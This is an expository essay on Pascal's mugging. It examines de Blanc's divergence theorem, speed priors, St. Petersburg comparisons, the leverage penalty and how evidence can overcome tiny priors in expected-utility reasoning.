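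The lower bound ρ(i) can fall towards zero as quickly as any computable function, so it is not a floor. De Blanc's example is ρ(i) = 2⁻ⁱ, where i is the program's position in the list. The millionth program is only about 20 bits long, so its Solomonoff weight is around one in a million, but this lower bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. In general, an n-bit program comes at around position 2ⁿ, so its bound is around 2^−(2ⁿ). A prior that steep would reduce the contributions in the earlier table to around 1 each, but other hypotheses have rewards that grow faster still. As with a floor, once the agent has fixed its probabilities, some hypothesis always has a reward large enough to more than make up for its improbability. A steeper penalty doesn't help as long as a computer can calculate it from the program's text alone.

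De Blanc had already proved a simpler version in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). In that version, the environment just turns one number into another, and a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

### De Blanc's own exits

De Blanc suggests four changes, any of which would avoid the theorem. The simplest may be to use a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges but gives up one of Pascal's commitments. AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent with a Solomonoff prior, already has one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as maximising a discounted sum of rewards. The rewards come from a finite set and the discount factors have a finite total, so the sum is bounded.

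Another change is to stop basing utility on perceptions. De Blanc thinks that basing it on them may be his most questionable assumption, since it resembles assuming that people care about their perception of their family and not about the family itself. Without this assumption his theorem no longer applies, but the sum can still diverge. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* constructs a program that contains a copy of everything you have observed so far and then simulates one long, happy life m↑↑↑m times. The program needs a fixed C bits plus about log₂ m bits to specify m, so its weight is about 2⁻ᶜ/m. Its value is proportional to m↑↑↑m, so the sum over all m diverges. This assumes that a second copy of a happy life is worth as much as the first. Someone who denies that repetition adds value could reject this example, but Pascal has already said that 2,000 happy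 days are exactly twice as good as 1,000.

Utility could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, which has no upper limit, and he states that expected utility is then finite. That is right if environment i has a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, because its output has a complexity of only about log₂ i. It is wrong for the Solomonoff prior. For each length L, about 2ᴸ environments output an L-digit binary number followed only by zeros. Each has a weight of at least about 2⁻ᴸ/L², where the L² accounts for specifying the number's length, and most have a complexity of about L. Together they contribute at least about L × 1/L², or 1/L, to expected utility, and the sum of 1/L over all lengths is infinite. In any case, uncomputable utility doesn't help Pascal, because he values happy days, which he can count.

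### Penalising running time

The remaining option is to consider fewer environments. One systematic way to do this is to penalise a hypothesis for the computation it requires as well as for its length. Yudkowsky raised this idea in 2007 but doubted it, writing, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?"

It does solve the problem in cases like Pascal's. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a prior in which an n-bit program that runs for t steps gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ/t. Suppose that it takes at least one step to compute each happy day. A program that runs for t steps can then produce at most t days, so it contributes at most

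t × 2⁻ⁿ/t = 2⁻ⁿ

to expected utility. The values of 2⁻ⁿ for all the competing programs add up to at most 1, so the total is finite, however cleverly a program names a large number. This prior also avoids de Blanc's first assumption. Filan and colleagues prove that everything that takes more than t steps to compute has a total probability of at most 1/t. An environment that goes on forever takes more than t steps for every t, so its probability is zero.

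The solution depends on what the agent values. If an agent gained x utils from reading the number x on a screen, a program could display "3↑↑↑↑3" in a few steps and incur almost no penalty. Pascal wants the days themselves, but even for him the penalty works only because his utility grows no faster than the number of days. If x days were worth x² utils, a program that produced one day per step would contribute 2⁻ⁿ × t to his expected utility, and the sum could diverge again.

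Before the mugging was proposed, Jürgen Schmidhuber had already given a reason to adopt such a prior, apart from its convenience. In *The New AI* (2003), he assumes that a machine computes everything we observe, and argues that such a machine would plausibly have limited resources. He therefore postulates that the total probability of everything that takes more than time t to compute falls at least as fast as 1/t. He calls the resulting distribution the Speed Prior, and the prior that Filan and colleagues study is a variant of it.

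Schmidhuber also uses this penalty to make predictions about physics. He predicts that the probability that the universe will last 2ⁿ times longer than it has lasted so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and that apparently random events, such as neutron decay, follow some fast, undiscovered rule. He also predicts that large quantum computers will not work well, because simulating them would take too many resources. The penalty is more than a patch for Pascal's mugging because these predictions can be tested. A large quantum computer that worked as designed would be strong evidence against it.

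Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead him to conclude that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies. If faking the sky took 10⁶⁰ times fewer steps than computing it, the speed prior would favour the fake by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰, or 2¹⁹⁹. The program for the fake could then be almost 200 bits longer than the program for real physics and still be more probable. A speed prior can nevertheless predict well. Filan and colleagues show that if a fairly fast deterministic program generates a sequence, a predictor based on their prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But a good enough backdrop would look the same as real galaxies, so a prior could predict accurately and still be open to Yudkowsky's objection. In 2013 he proposed combining the complexity penalty with a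 penalty for the number of people you could affect if the hypothesis were true.

Averaging over rival views could leave Pascal with a probability floor, and it also removes the speed prior's protection. If an agent gives even 1% weight to the ordinary Solomonoff prior, every program keeps at least 1% of its Solomonoff weight, so a sum that diverges under that prior still diverges under the average.

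## A probability that falls in step with the reward

Pascal could simply stipulate that his probability falls as fast as the promise grows. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal does so with the first function he offers. He puts the chance of even one day of bliss at about one in a billion, and expects it to go down from there as the reciprocal function

p(x) = 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The 1,000 keeps p(x) nearly level for small promises, so p(x) only halves between 1 day and 1,000 days. Once x is far above 1,000, doubling the promise nearly halves the probability. The value of an offer, x × p(x), is about a billionth of a util for 1 day and half a millionth for 1,000 days. This value stays below a millionth of a util however large the promise is, so no offer from this mugger alone is worth a wallet valued at 1 util.

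The mugger tells Pascal to do the whole calculation anyway. Pascal has not heard a figure yet, so he weights each offer by his promise distribution, q(x) = 1/2ˣ. The mugger finds this rather pessimistic, with some justice, since it makes the average promise two days. The expected gain is then the sum, over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of

n / (2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (n + 1,000))

The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ utils, not about 1 × 10⁻⁹ as Hiller and Hasan report. In every term large enough to matter, n is tiny compared with 1,000, so the term is close to n/2ⁿ divided by 10⁹, and the values of n/2ⁿ add up to 2. The error doesn't affect their argument, because either total is far too small to justify handing over a wallet.

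Pascal's pessimism about the promise makes no difference either. The sum is an average of x × p(x), weighted by q(x). Every value of x × p(x) is below a millionth, so the average is too, whatever the weights. If q(x) were proportional to 1/x², for example, the average promise would be infinite, but Pascal's expected gain would still be less than a millionth of a util.

### The Boss

At this point the mugger waves over his Boss, who has much greater powers. If he was going to promise Pascal x days, she will arrange for 2ˣ others just like him to promise silently the same number of days each. The mugger argues that each of them is presumably no less likely to come through than he is. If so, every term in the sum has to be multiplied by 2ⁿ. This cancels the 2ⁿ that came from Pascal's promise distribution and leaves

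n / (10⁶ × (n + 1,000))

These terms climb from a billionth towards a millionth, so their sum has no limit. It grows very slowly at first, reaching about 0.0003 utils after 1,000 terms and about 0.095 after 100,000. It passes the value of the wallet only after about 1.007 million terms, and each million terms after that adds roughly another util.

Pascal protests that the story about the others sounds crazy, and puts the probability that the mugger is serious about them at one in 1,000 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁸). The mugger invites him to divide the sum by 1,000 quadrillion. The terms now approach 10⁻²⁴, so the total takes about 10²⁴ terms to reach 1 util, but it still grows without limit.

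Expected values add up whether or not the events are connected, so the mugger doesn't need to assume that his colleagues act independently. Independence would make his story harder to believe. A promise of 40 days would involve about 1.1 trillion muggers, each with a chance of about one in a billion of delivering. On average more than 1,000 of them would deliver, and if they acted independently, Pascal would be practically certain to receive magical days of bliss from somebody. It is more natural to suppose that the muggers succeed or fail together, because they all depend on the Boss. Then p(x) is the probability that Pascal receives all x × 2ˣ days, and the expected gain is the same.

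The Boss picks the number of recruits after hearing q(x), so that the sum diverges. If Pascal had chosen a promise distribution of 2/3ˣ, which also adds up to 1, then 2ˣ muggers would have given him an expected gain of only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ utils, and the Boss would have needed 3ˣ of them to make the sum diverge. Pascal complains that this doesn't seem fair, given their earlier argument about naming a reward after hearing the odds. He has a point, since Bostrom's mugger likewise picked his promise after hearing a probability. The mugger answers that he asked only for the odds on his own promises, and that the recruits are other people.

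### The St. Petersburg game

Pascal thinks he has seen this trick before. A week earlier, he took the advice of someone who used expected value theory and paid a million rubles to play a coin-tossing game in St. Petersburg, but he won only four rubles.

In the standard version, you toss a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, you win 2ⁿ dollars. You have a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on, and the expected payoff is

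(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed an early version with a die in 1713. The paradox takes its name from the St. Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel published a paper on it in 1738.

The encyclopedia quotes an argument by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that helps explain how the game could be worth more than any of its possible prizes, all of which are finite. If the house calls the game off after 10 tosses without heads, the game is worth $10. With a limit of 11 tosses it is worth $11, and so on. The full game is at least as good as each of these shortened games, so it should be worth paying any finite amount to play. Yet you have a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4, and someone who pays a million, as Pascal did, has less than a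 one in 500,000 chance of getting it back.

Daniel Bernoulli's solution was that each extra dollar matters less the more you have. This works for the original prizes, but the house can restore the paradox by raising them enough to compensate. In modern versions, the prize is therefore 2ⁿ units of utility, whatever goods that takes.

The likeness to the Boss's offer is closer than Pascal's complaint suggests. Pascal's uncertainty about which figure the mugger will name plays the role of the coin, because his promise distribution, 1/2ˣ, is exactly the probability that the first heads arrives on toss x. With the Boss involved, his sum is therefore the expectation of a St. Petersburg game that pays n × 2ⁿ × p(n) utils on toss n. For large n this is about a millionth of the usual prize, so each term adds nearly a millionth to the expectation, compared with 1 in the original game.

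The mugger accepts the formal resemblance but insists that his own offer is better. He gives several reasons:

- A St. Petersburg player runs two risks, an unlucky toss and a house that doesn't pay. Pascal runs only the second.
- The house had to supply a coin and show that it was good for the money. (Pascal did check, and saw stacks of cash.) The mugger needs neither.
- Money loses value as you get more of it, and people in St. Petersburg have limited time to enjoy it. The mugger can offer anything Pascal likes.
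- The mugger's offer is open all the time. Pascal could wire 1,000 livres at any moment, and readers can imagine that the next person they talk to is secretly the mugger.

The first of these is based on the number of kinds of risk, not their size. An honest St. Petersburg house always pays at least $2, whereas Pascal's chance of getting anything from the mugger is about one in a billion. Pascal also faces a version of the other risk, because until he hears the figure, he may be giving up his wallet for a promise of one day.

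Hiller and Hasan give more weight to the bank's limited funds. In a footnote, they cite the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who replied to the St. Petersburg paradox that anyone who offers the game "is a liar", because he is pretending to have an unlimited bank. This is a serious objection to the game as a commercial offer. If the house has 2⁴⁰ dollars, a little over a trillion, and hands over everything it has when it can't pay in full, the game is worth just $41. But Pascal needs only some chance that the mugger will keep the promise, and the mugger doesn't have to prove anything in advance, so Hiller and Hasan conclude that the mugging is in this way the deeper paradox.

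But the St. Petersburg house can make the same kind of bare promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the house never owes more than a finite sum, so it could raise the money after the toss, and that the prizes could be pleasurable experiences or days in Heaven. According to Hájek's *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, Jeffrey himself considered a game that pays 2ⁿ years of life in good health. Hájek also observes that you don't have to believe the house. If you put the probability that the offer is genuine at one in a trillion, the expectation is a trillionth of infinity, which is still infinite. A small chance of payment is therefore enough for the house's offer, as it is supposed to be for the mugger's.

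That leaves the fact that the mugger's offer is always open. This is a real difference, but it turns out to weaken his case.

### How an infinite expectation spreads

A low probability can cancel a large finite reward but not an infinite expectation. If you multiply 1 + 1 + 1 + … by a trillionth, you get infinitely many terms of a trillionth each, and their sum still exceeds any finite number. Pascal therefore gained nothing by dividing by 1,000 quadrillion. To make the total finite, he would have had to divide by infinity, which amounts to giving the Boss's story a probability of zero.

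Pascal's other options also have infinite expected utility, which Hájek and Jackson discuss as an objection to Pascal's Wager. If you let a coin toss decide whether you wager for God, your expected utility is half of infinity plus something finite, which is infinite. It is also infinite if you wager only when ticket number 1 wins a lottery with a million tickets. By the standard calculation, these strategies are exactly as good as wagering outright. The same holds for St. Petersburg gambles, even though their prizes are all finite. Ord (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that standard theory assigns the same infinite value to a one-half chance of playing the game as to playing it for certain.

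Suppose Pascal keeps his wallet tonight, but there is some chance, perhaps one in a billion, that he will change his mind next year and send the mugger 1,000 livres. If the Boss's offer has an infinite expectation and stays open, then refusing tonight has an infinite expectation too. Paying and refusing then have the same expected utility, so maximising expected utility gives Pascal no reason to choose one over the other. The conclusion that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal draws in the second part of his quadrilemma, "I should give you my wallet", therefore doesn't follow. The mugger could have avoided this problem by saying that the offer expires at midnight, although Pascal might still come across some other gamble with an infinite expectation.

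The mugger could still show that Pascal should hand over his wallet by using a theory that ranks infinite expectations, such as Ord's, which uses an extended number system to make a better chance of the same gamble worth more. Without such a theory, Pascal has no reason to hand over the wallet, but he has no reason to keep it either, and a dishonest house could exploit him. Hájek describes an agent who would pay a million dollars for a St. Petersburg game and would just as readily pay a million for a tiny probability of playing one. The house can keep lowering that probability without the agent objecting, until it is almost certain to keep the million and give nothing back.

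It therefore matters a good deal whether a probability that falls in step with the reward really does produce an infinite expectation.

### What falls in step with what?

Hiller and Hasan's second option is a function that "decreases at the same rate as the rewards increase". They say this leaves Pascal with something similar to a St. Petersburg game. Their wording could mean at least three different things, which they do not distinguish, so the analysis from here on adds to their article.

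**The probability that an offer is honoured.** Let R be the total payoff of an offer, meaning everything Pascal would receive if everyone involved delivered. Suppose that, once he has heard the offer, his probability of receiving R is at most c/R for some constant c. The offer is then worth at most

R × c/R = c

This holds for every offer the mugger could make. If Pascal must decide before hearing the offer, his expected gain is an average of numbers no greater than c, so it is also at most c, however the promises are distributed. Pascal's function for a single mugger is an example, with R = x and c = 10⁻⁶.

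**The tail probability.** This is the probability of receiving at least a given amount. Suppose that Pascal's probability of receiving x days or more is c/x. For a whole number of days, the expected number is the probability of receiving at least 1, plus the probability of receiving at least 2, and so on. (If you receive 3 days, you are counted once each under "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3".) Pascal's expectation is then

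c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

The series in brackets has no finite sum, so the expectation is infinite however small c is. The chance of winning at least a given amount in the St. Petersburg game falls in the same way. For example, the chance of winning at least $8 is the chance of two tails in a row, which is 1/4, or 2/8. In general, the chance of winning at least 2ⁿ dollars is 2/2ⁿ.

Such tails are less unusual than the paradox makes them seem. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the example of the reciprocal of a number picked at random between 0 and 1. The reciprocal is above 100 whenever the number is below 1/100, so the chance of exceeding x is 1/x and the mean is infinite. More generally, they describe tails that fall roughly in proportion to 1/x^α, which have an infinite mean if α is below 1. In the studies they review, estimates of α are around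 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Real losses have some upper limit, but these models can fit the data better than models with a finite mean.

**The probability of each exact amount.** Suppose that Pascal's probability of receiving exactly x days is c/x for every whole number x. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But their sum is c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which eventually exceeds 1. With c = 10⁻⁶, this happens at around 10⁴³⁴²⁹⁴ days. Nobody can consistently hold these probabilities, so this version doesn't give Pascal a meaningful expected reward.

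The first two conditions are easy to run together, since both have the form c/x. In fact, Pascal can't satisfy both of them with a single mugger. To receive at least x days through a promise, he has to hear a promise of at least x days, and the mugger has to keep it. If p(x) is at most c/x, then

chance of receiving at least x ≤ (c/x) × chance that the promise is at least x

The last factor shrinks to zero as x grows, because the mugger will name some finite number. The tail probability therefore falls faster than any fixed multiple of 1/x. Even if it falls only slightly faster, the expectation stays below c.

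### Why the Boss's offer works

The Boss gets around the bound c on Pascal's expected gain by increasing the total payoff without changing the probability. With her help, a promise of x days brings Pascal R = x × 2ˣ days, but the mugger still has him use p(x), which depends on x alone.

The effect is easiest to see when the mugger names a figure, so that q(x) drops out:

| Days promised by each mugger, x | Total payoff, R | p(x) | Value of the offer, R × p(x) | Value if Pascal applies his function to R |
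|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,240 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 utils | 0.9 millionths of a util |
| 20 | about 21 million | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 utils | just under a millionth |
| 26 | about 1.7 billion | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 utils | just under a millionth |
| 84 | about 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ utils | just under a millionth |

From the top row to the bottom, the total payoff grows by a factor of more than 10²³, but the probability drops by about 7%. Pascal's probability falls only about as fast as the logarithm of R grows, which is too slow to offset the growth in what he stands to receive.

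The table also shows that the Boss doesn't need a divergent sum. A promise of 26 days from each mugger already makes the offer worth more than the wallet. If Pascal divides by 1,000 quadrillion, 84 days from each is enough, because 1.5 × 10¹⁸ utils becomes 1.5. The offer resembles St. Petersburg only while the figure is unknown. Once the mugger has named it, he is offering a finite reward that is too large for the probability attached to it, as Bostrom's mugger did.

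So the charge against the second option, as Hiller and Hasan state it, fails. A probability that falls in step with the total payoff doesn't lead to a St. Petersburg game, and as long as c is smaller than the value of the wallet, Pascal should keep it. He doesn't even need a new formula. He chose the reciprocal function because it "decreases just as fast as the days of bliss increase", and the days that the other muggers would give him are days of bliss as well. If he puts R where he had put x, the Boss's best offer is worth less than a millionth of a util. (Hiller and Hasan's Pascal switches to a steeper function instead. Only after the mugger has called that ad hoc does he object that he had assumed there were no other muggers.)

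### What is left of the charge

R has a drawback when many people make promises at once. Suppose two million unconnected strangers each promise Pascal 10¹⁸ days for the same wallet. If he judges each of them as he would a lone mugger, each promise is worth just under a millionth of a util, but together they are worth nearly 2 utils, so he should hand over the wallet. To keep their combined value below a millionth of a util, he has to find each stranger two million times less credible than if that stranger had come alone.

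This is reasonable when everyone works for the Boss, because the promises then all depend on one claim, that she can provide an enormous number of days, and the muggers just deliver them. It is much stranger when the promises are unconnected, since a promise made by somebody else in another alley seems no reason to trust this man less. The mugger's remark that the others are no less likely to come through than he is is somewhat persuasive here. Pascal could choose a smaller c to allow for more strangers, but for any c above zero, enough strangers would offset the reduction.

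The second difficulty arises when a coin determines the prize. Suppose the mugger offers Pascal a St. Petersburg game with a prize of 2ⁿ happy days if the first heads comes on toss n. If Pascal applies his function to each prize, his expected gain is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ utils, so the bound holds and he should decline. But he then has to believe that the mugger is less likely to deliver the prize after a longer run of tails. When the mugger chooses the figure himself, the choice can be evidence about whether he is honest, so Pascal can start with some positive probability that the man is a genuine Operator and lower it as the figure gets larger. The tosses of a fair coin give no such evidence.

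Let g be the probability that the mugger would pay whatever the coin decided. Pascal's probability of being paid R days, if the coin gives him R days, is then at least g. If that probability is also at most c/R for every R, then g is at most c/R for every R, so g must be zero. Pascal can still give a positive probability to a mugger who pays up to 10¹⁰⁰ days, or up to any other limit, but he has to be certain that he isn't dealing with one who has no limit. In this respect the St. Petersburg game is harder for Pascal than the mugging, the opposite of what Hiller and Hasan's mugger claims.

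Hájek raises a similar objection to Jeffrey's claim that nobody could ever host a genuine St. Petersburg game. Regularity, a principle Jeffrey was sympathetic to, rules out treating a contingent claim like this as certain. Hájek also considers a solution close to Pascal's. You might assign a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the first heads coming on toss 100, and a far smaller probability to that happening and the bank paying 2¹⁰⁰ dollars. If your doubts grow quickly enough with the size of the prize, the expectation is finite.

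Hájek replies, "Well, you may. Or you may not." The probability calculus allows such doubts but doesn't require them. It also allows you to be certain that the bank will pay every prize, which makes the expectation infinite again. He also finds it odd that rationality should forbid a set of probabilities when the prizes grow exponentially but permit the same set when they grow more slowly.

Pascal's function is in the same position. It is consistent, and applying it to the total payoff keeps him from handing over his wallet, but the only reason he has given for it so far is that the odds fall as the promise grows. When the prizes are money, Jeffrey can point to the limits of actual banks. Pascal needs a comparable reason to think that the probability of receiving days of bliss from the Seventh Dimension falls at least as fast as the number of days rises.

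## Reasons for penalising large rewards, and what evidence can then do

In 2007, while discussing the threat in Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested, as a reason for penalising large rewards, that scenarios in which vast numbers of people get hurt should have little to do with what any random person claims they can cause. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky develops this into what he calls a leverage penalty, which reduces a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of people you could affect if it were true.

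### Few people can decide the fate of many

In a world of 1,000 people where each person's fate depends on one person's decision, at most ten people can each decide the fate of 100 others, because together those ten would decide all 1,000 fates. A randomly chosen inhabitant therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the fate of 100 people.

Real responsibility is less tidy. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to count as solely responsible for an event, and up to ten events of similar weight to settle one person's fate. Each fate then lies with at most 10 × 10 = 100 people. In a world of N people, there are at most 100N pairs made up of a decider and someone whose fate they decide. Anyone who decides for X people takes up X of these pairs, so at most 100N/X people can do so. A random person's chance of being one of them is at most

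(100N/X) / N = 100/X

The population N cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how many people exist.

The same count shows that the average person decides at most 100 fates, since there are at most 100N pairs among N people. So if you have no idea which person you are, or which of many finite worlds you live in, you should expect to decide at most 100 fates. This makes the expectation finite, which a tail probability that falls like 100/X would not guarantee by itself. But the limit is still far too high to justify refusing the mugger, since most people would give up five dollars to save 100 lives. The rest of the case for refusing has to come from the improbability of the mugger's story.

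In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen objects that the argument is too pessimistic about ordinary problems. If trillions of people will live with the future climate, the argument implies that we should start by giving humanity about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to do anything about global warming. The usual answer is that evidence can overcome this starting probability.

Branwen's other objection is harder to answer. The universe may contain infinitely many people, in which case the counting argument fails. If person 1 decides the fates of the first X people, person 2 those of the next X, and so on, then everyone decides X fates, although no fate depends on more than one person. Branwen thinks a theory of rationality shouldn't depend on what cosmologists currently believe. Yudkowsky replies that if the trouble arises only with infinity, perhaps the problem is with infinity itself.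 He may be right, but this protects Pascal only if Pascal is certain of it.

### Branwen's case for a linear prior

Branwen has a separate argument for making the probability proportional to 1/x, which he calls a linear prior. A mugger might be a machine running any program, and no computation can determine what every program will do. So no agent can work out exactly what fraction of muggers keep their promises, and every prior about them will be wrong in some cases. Branwen recommends the linear prior because he thinks its errors do the least harm.

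If the probability falls more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger can raise his offer until the agent accepts, and if it falls faster, he can split the offer into smaller ones. For example, if an agent refuses to pay $20 for some enormous reward, the mugger can ask for a penny 2,000 times, promising a 2,000th of the reward each time. Smaller promises are more credible, so the agent may accept every one and lose the same $20. Branwen claims that an agent with a linear prior would treat the whole and the parts alike.

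This isn't true of p(x) = c/x. The whole offer is worth c. Each of the parts is worth

(x / 2,000) × (2,000c / x) = c

so together they are worth 2,000c. If c is worth a dollar to the agent, it will refuse the $20 deal and then hand over $20 in pennies. Splitting makes no difference only when p(x) doesn't fall at all, and then the mugger can raise his offer instead.

Branwen's claim does hold if the probability also depends on the price, as in k × price/reward. Every offer is then worth k times its price, so the agent refuses them all if k is below 1. Branwen seems to have something like this in mind, because he describes an agent that accepts every mugging with a constant of 1.1 and none with 0.9. But under this rule, asking for more money makes a mugger more believable, which is hard to defend. Treating the 2,000 requests as a single offer with one total payoff would also protect the agent,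 but it would work just as well with a faster-falling prior, so Branwen would lose his reason for preferring the linear one.

He adds that an agent with k above 1 would learn from broken promises. Each one lowers the constant until the agent stops paying, so its losses are finite. This gives some protection to an agent that meets many muggers who each ask for a little, but much less to one whose first mugger asks for everything it owns.

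Branwen also hopes to derive the linear prior from complexity. He conjectures that the shortest description of 3↑↑↑↑3, averaged over all possible languages, is about 3↑↑↑↑3 symbols long. Even if he were right, a complexity penalty would give a description of x bits a prior of 2⁻ˣ, which falls much faster than 1/x. Hanson's argument therefore better supports a prior that falls as 1/x, because it at least identifies a fact about the world that would produce one.

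### The agent who cannot believe

Such low priors are a problem because evidence may be unable to raise them. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits. An observation gives k bits of evidence for a hypothesis if it is 2ᵏ times more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻ᵏ needs about k bits to reach even odds. Getting that many bits is often easy. For example, any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but watching the tosses is enough to convince you that it occurred.

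| Claim | Prior | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity can affect a trillion future people | 10⁻¹² | 40 bits |
| The mugger will deliver 10¹⁸ happy days, on Pascal's reciprocal function | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 bits |
| Earth's people can decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 226 bits |
| You can save a googolplex of lives | 1 in 10^(10¹⁰⁰) | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

The third row is Yudkowsky's rough estimate of our actual situation. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, each for about a century at most. If things go well, their descendants might turn the galaxies within reach into the equivalent of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The chance of finding yourself among the 10¹¹ is then 10⁻⁶⁹, or 10⁻⁶⁸ if there are ten decisions of similar weight. Evidence can overcome a prior this small, because your eyes send your brain around a megabit per second, and looking around a room gives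 you experiences that, taken at face value, only Earthlings have. Yudkowsky concludes that the leverage penalty doesn't require anyone to be modest about their importance. If 10²⁰ simulations of your life existed for every real one, your expected influence would shrink by a factor of 10²⁰ but still be very large.

The post takes its title from the last row ("Muggle" means a person without magic in the Harry Potter books). A shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. You refuse, because you put your chance of being able to do so much good at around one in a googolplex. His clothes then turn into black robes, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. You can now accept that he has extraordinary powers, but you still refuse because you remain completely certain that he won't save a googolplex of people.

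Given the prior, this is correct. The chance that your neurons have randomly rearranged themselves to fake the whole scene is far higher than one in a googolplex, so the scene can't be strong enough evidence. Yudkowsky considers a century of experience at a megabit per second, in which each bit has at least a one in a trillion chance of being wrong. That is about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, each of which can change the odds by a factor of at most 10¹², so together they can change the odds by at most about 4 × 10¹⁶ orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky allows a much more generous 10²⁶ orders of magnitude, but overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex requires 10¹⁰⁰.

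A commenter on the post points out that a single bit of input can in principle carry any amount of evidence. If you had given a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to seeing a hole in the sky, then seeing one could justify believing something equally improbable. But you would need to have been absurdly confident in your eyesight to give it that probability. Another commenter replies that people hallucinate, and that light could even converge by chance into a convincing picture. Experience can't easily justify such confidence. Under a standard rule for learning from repetition, after you have seen n ones and no zeros, the chance that the next bit is a zero is 1/(n + 2), so you would need to watch about 3↑↑↑3 bits before a zero became that improbable.

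The penalty also affects beliefs that have nothing to do with muggers. Suppose you work at a physics institute, and a colleague shows you some simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy for computing and create about a googolplex of people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so if the equations are right, we can affect a googolplex of lives. The penalty would therefore lead you to reject the equations, despite how well they fit the data.

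She suggests that her actions might have perfectly balanced effects on that future. You answer that only about 100 billion people will have lived before it begins, so her share of the influence can hardly be below one in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion subtracts only 13 from its exponent of 10¹⁰⁰. She could keep the equations by concluding that she is hallucinating or that she isn't really living on the early Earth, but few physicists would consider either conclusion better than rejecting the equations.

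### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky noticed later that the agent doesn't have to believe the mugger in order to respond sensibly to him. Suppose the prior is 1/X for a promise to save X lives, and you would have given less than a one in a billion chance to seeing the sky open that day. The sight raises the probability to at least 10⁹/X. Multiplying by the reward gives

X × 10⁹/X = 10⁹

so paying five dollars saves at least a billion lives in expectation. In Yudkowsky's dialogue the agent hands over the money while explaining that the mugger is almost certainly lying.

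The result no longer depends on X. The mugger would get the same response if he promised 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3, so he can't improve his offer by naming a bigger number. He has to provide better evidence, which is what one would want.

Before any evidence, no offer from a single mugger is worth more than a millionth of a util to Pascal, so he should pay for a very large promise once the evidence favours the mugger by slightly more than a million to one. Suppose the mugger offers to predict coin tosses, and anyone who could deliver the promised days would certainly predict them correctly. The chance of predicting 20 tosses by luck is 1 in 1,048,576. After 19 correct predictions, a vast promise is worth about half a util, and after 20 it is worth slightly more than the wallet.

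This assumes that luck is the only alternative to magic. If Pascal also allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that the mugger can control the coin but won't deliver any happy days, then correct calls can never favour delivery by more than about 10,000 to 1. The offer's value stops rising at a hundredth of a util, because a cheat would also call the next thousand tosses correctly. The hole in the sky is likewise good evidence that the stranger has strange powers, but a powerful liar could have made it too.

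Yudkowsky calls his own argument "overly clever". He is uneasy about an agent that sees a hole in the sky and pays, yet still puts its chance of doing any good at 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. He says he would pay too, but would also start to wonder whether he had set the prior too low.

### A penny for a life

A leverage penalty alone leaves an agent vulnerable to muggers who ask for very little money. In Yudkowsky's example, the mugger asks for $5 to save 3↑↑↑3 people, and you give him a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. On average, the offer saves one life for $5, and you turn it down only because you know of charities that do better. You then ask whether he would save 3↑↑↑3/500 people for a penny, and he agrees. You give this a probability of 500/3↑↑↑3, so the offer still saves one life on average, now for a penny, and you pay him.

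Yudkowsky therefore adds the complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to specify, each of these offers is worth about 10⁻³⁰ lives, and a penny is too much to pay.

The second penalty also makes the sums finite. Without it, the agent could give a probability of 1/N to saving N people, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 people, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so the total is infinite. With both penalties, an n-bit hypothesis about saving X people has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ/X, and it contributes

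X × 2⁻ⁿ/X = 2⁻ⁿ

lives. As with the speed prior, these contributions add up to at most 1. (Simplicity isn't essential here, since any weights with a finite total would do.) Evidence can't make the sum infinite again. An observation that had a probability P can multiply the expected number of lives by at most 1/P.

De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this prior. The theorem requires a computable lower bound on each hypothesis's probability. Here the probability depends on how many people a program eventually produces, and no computer can work that out for every program.

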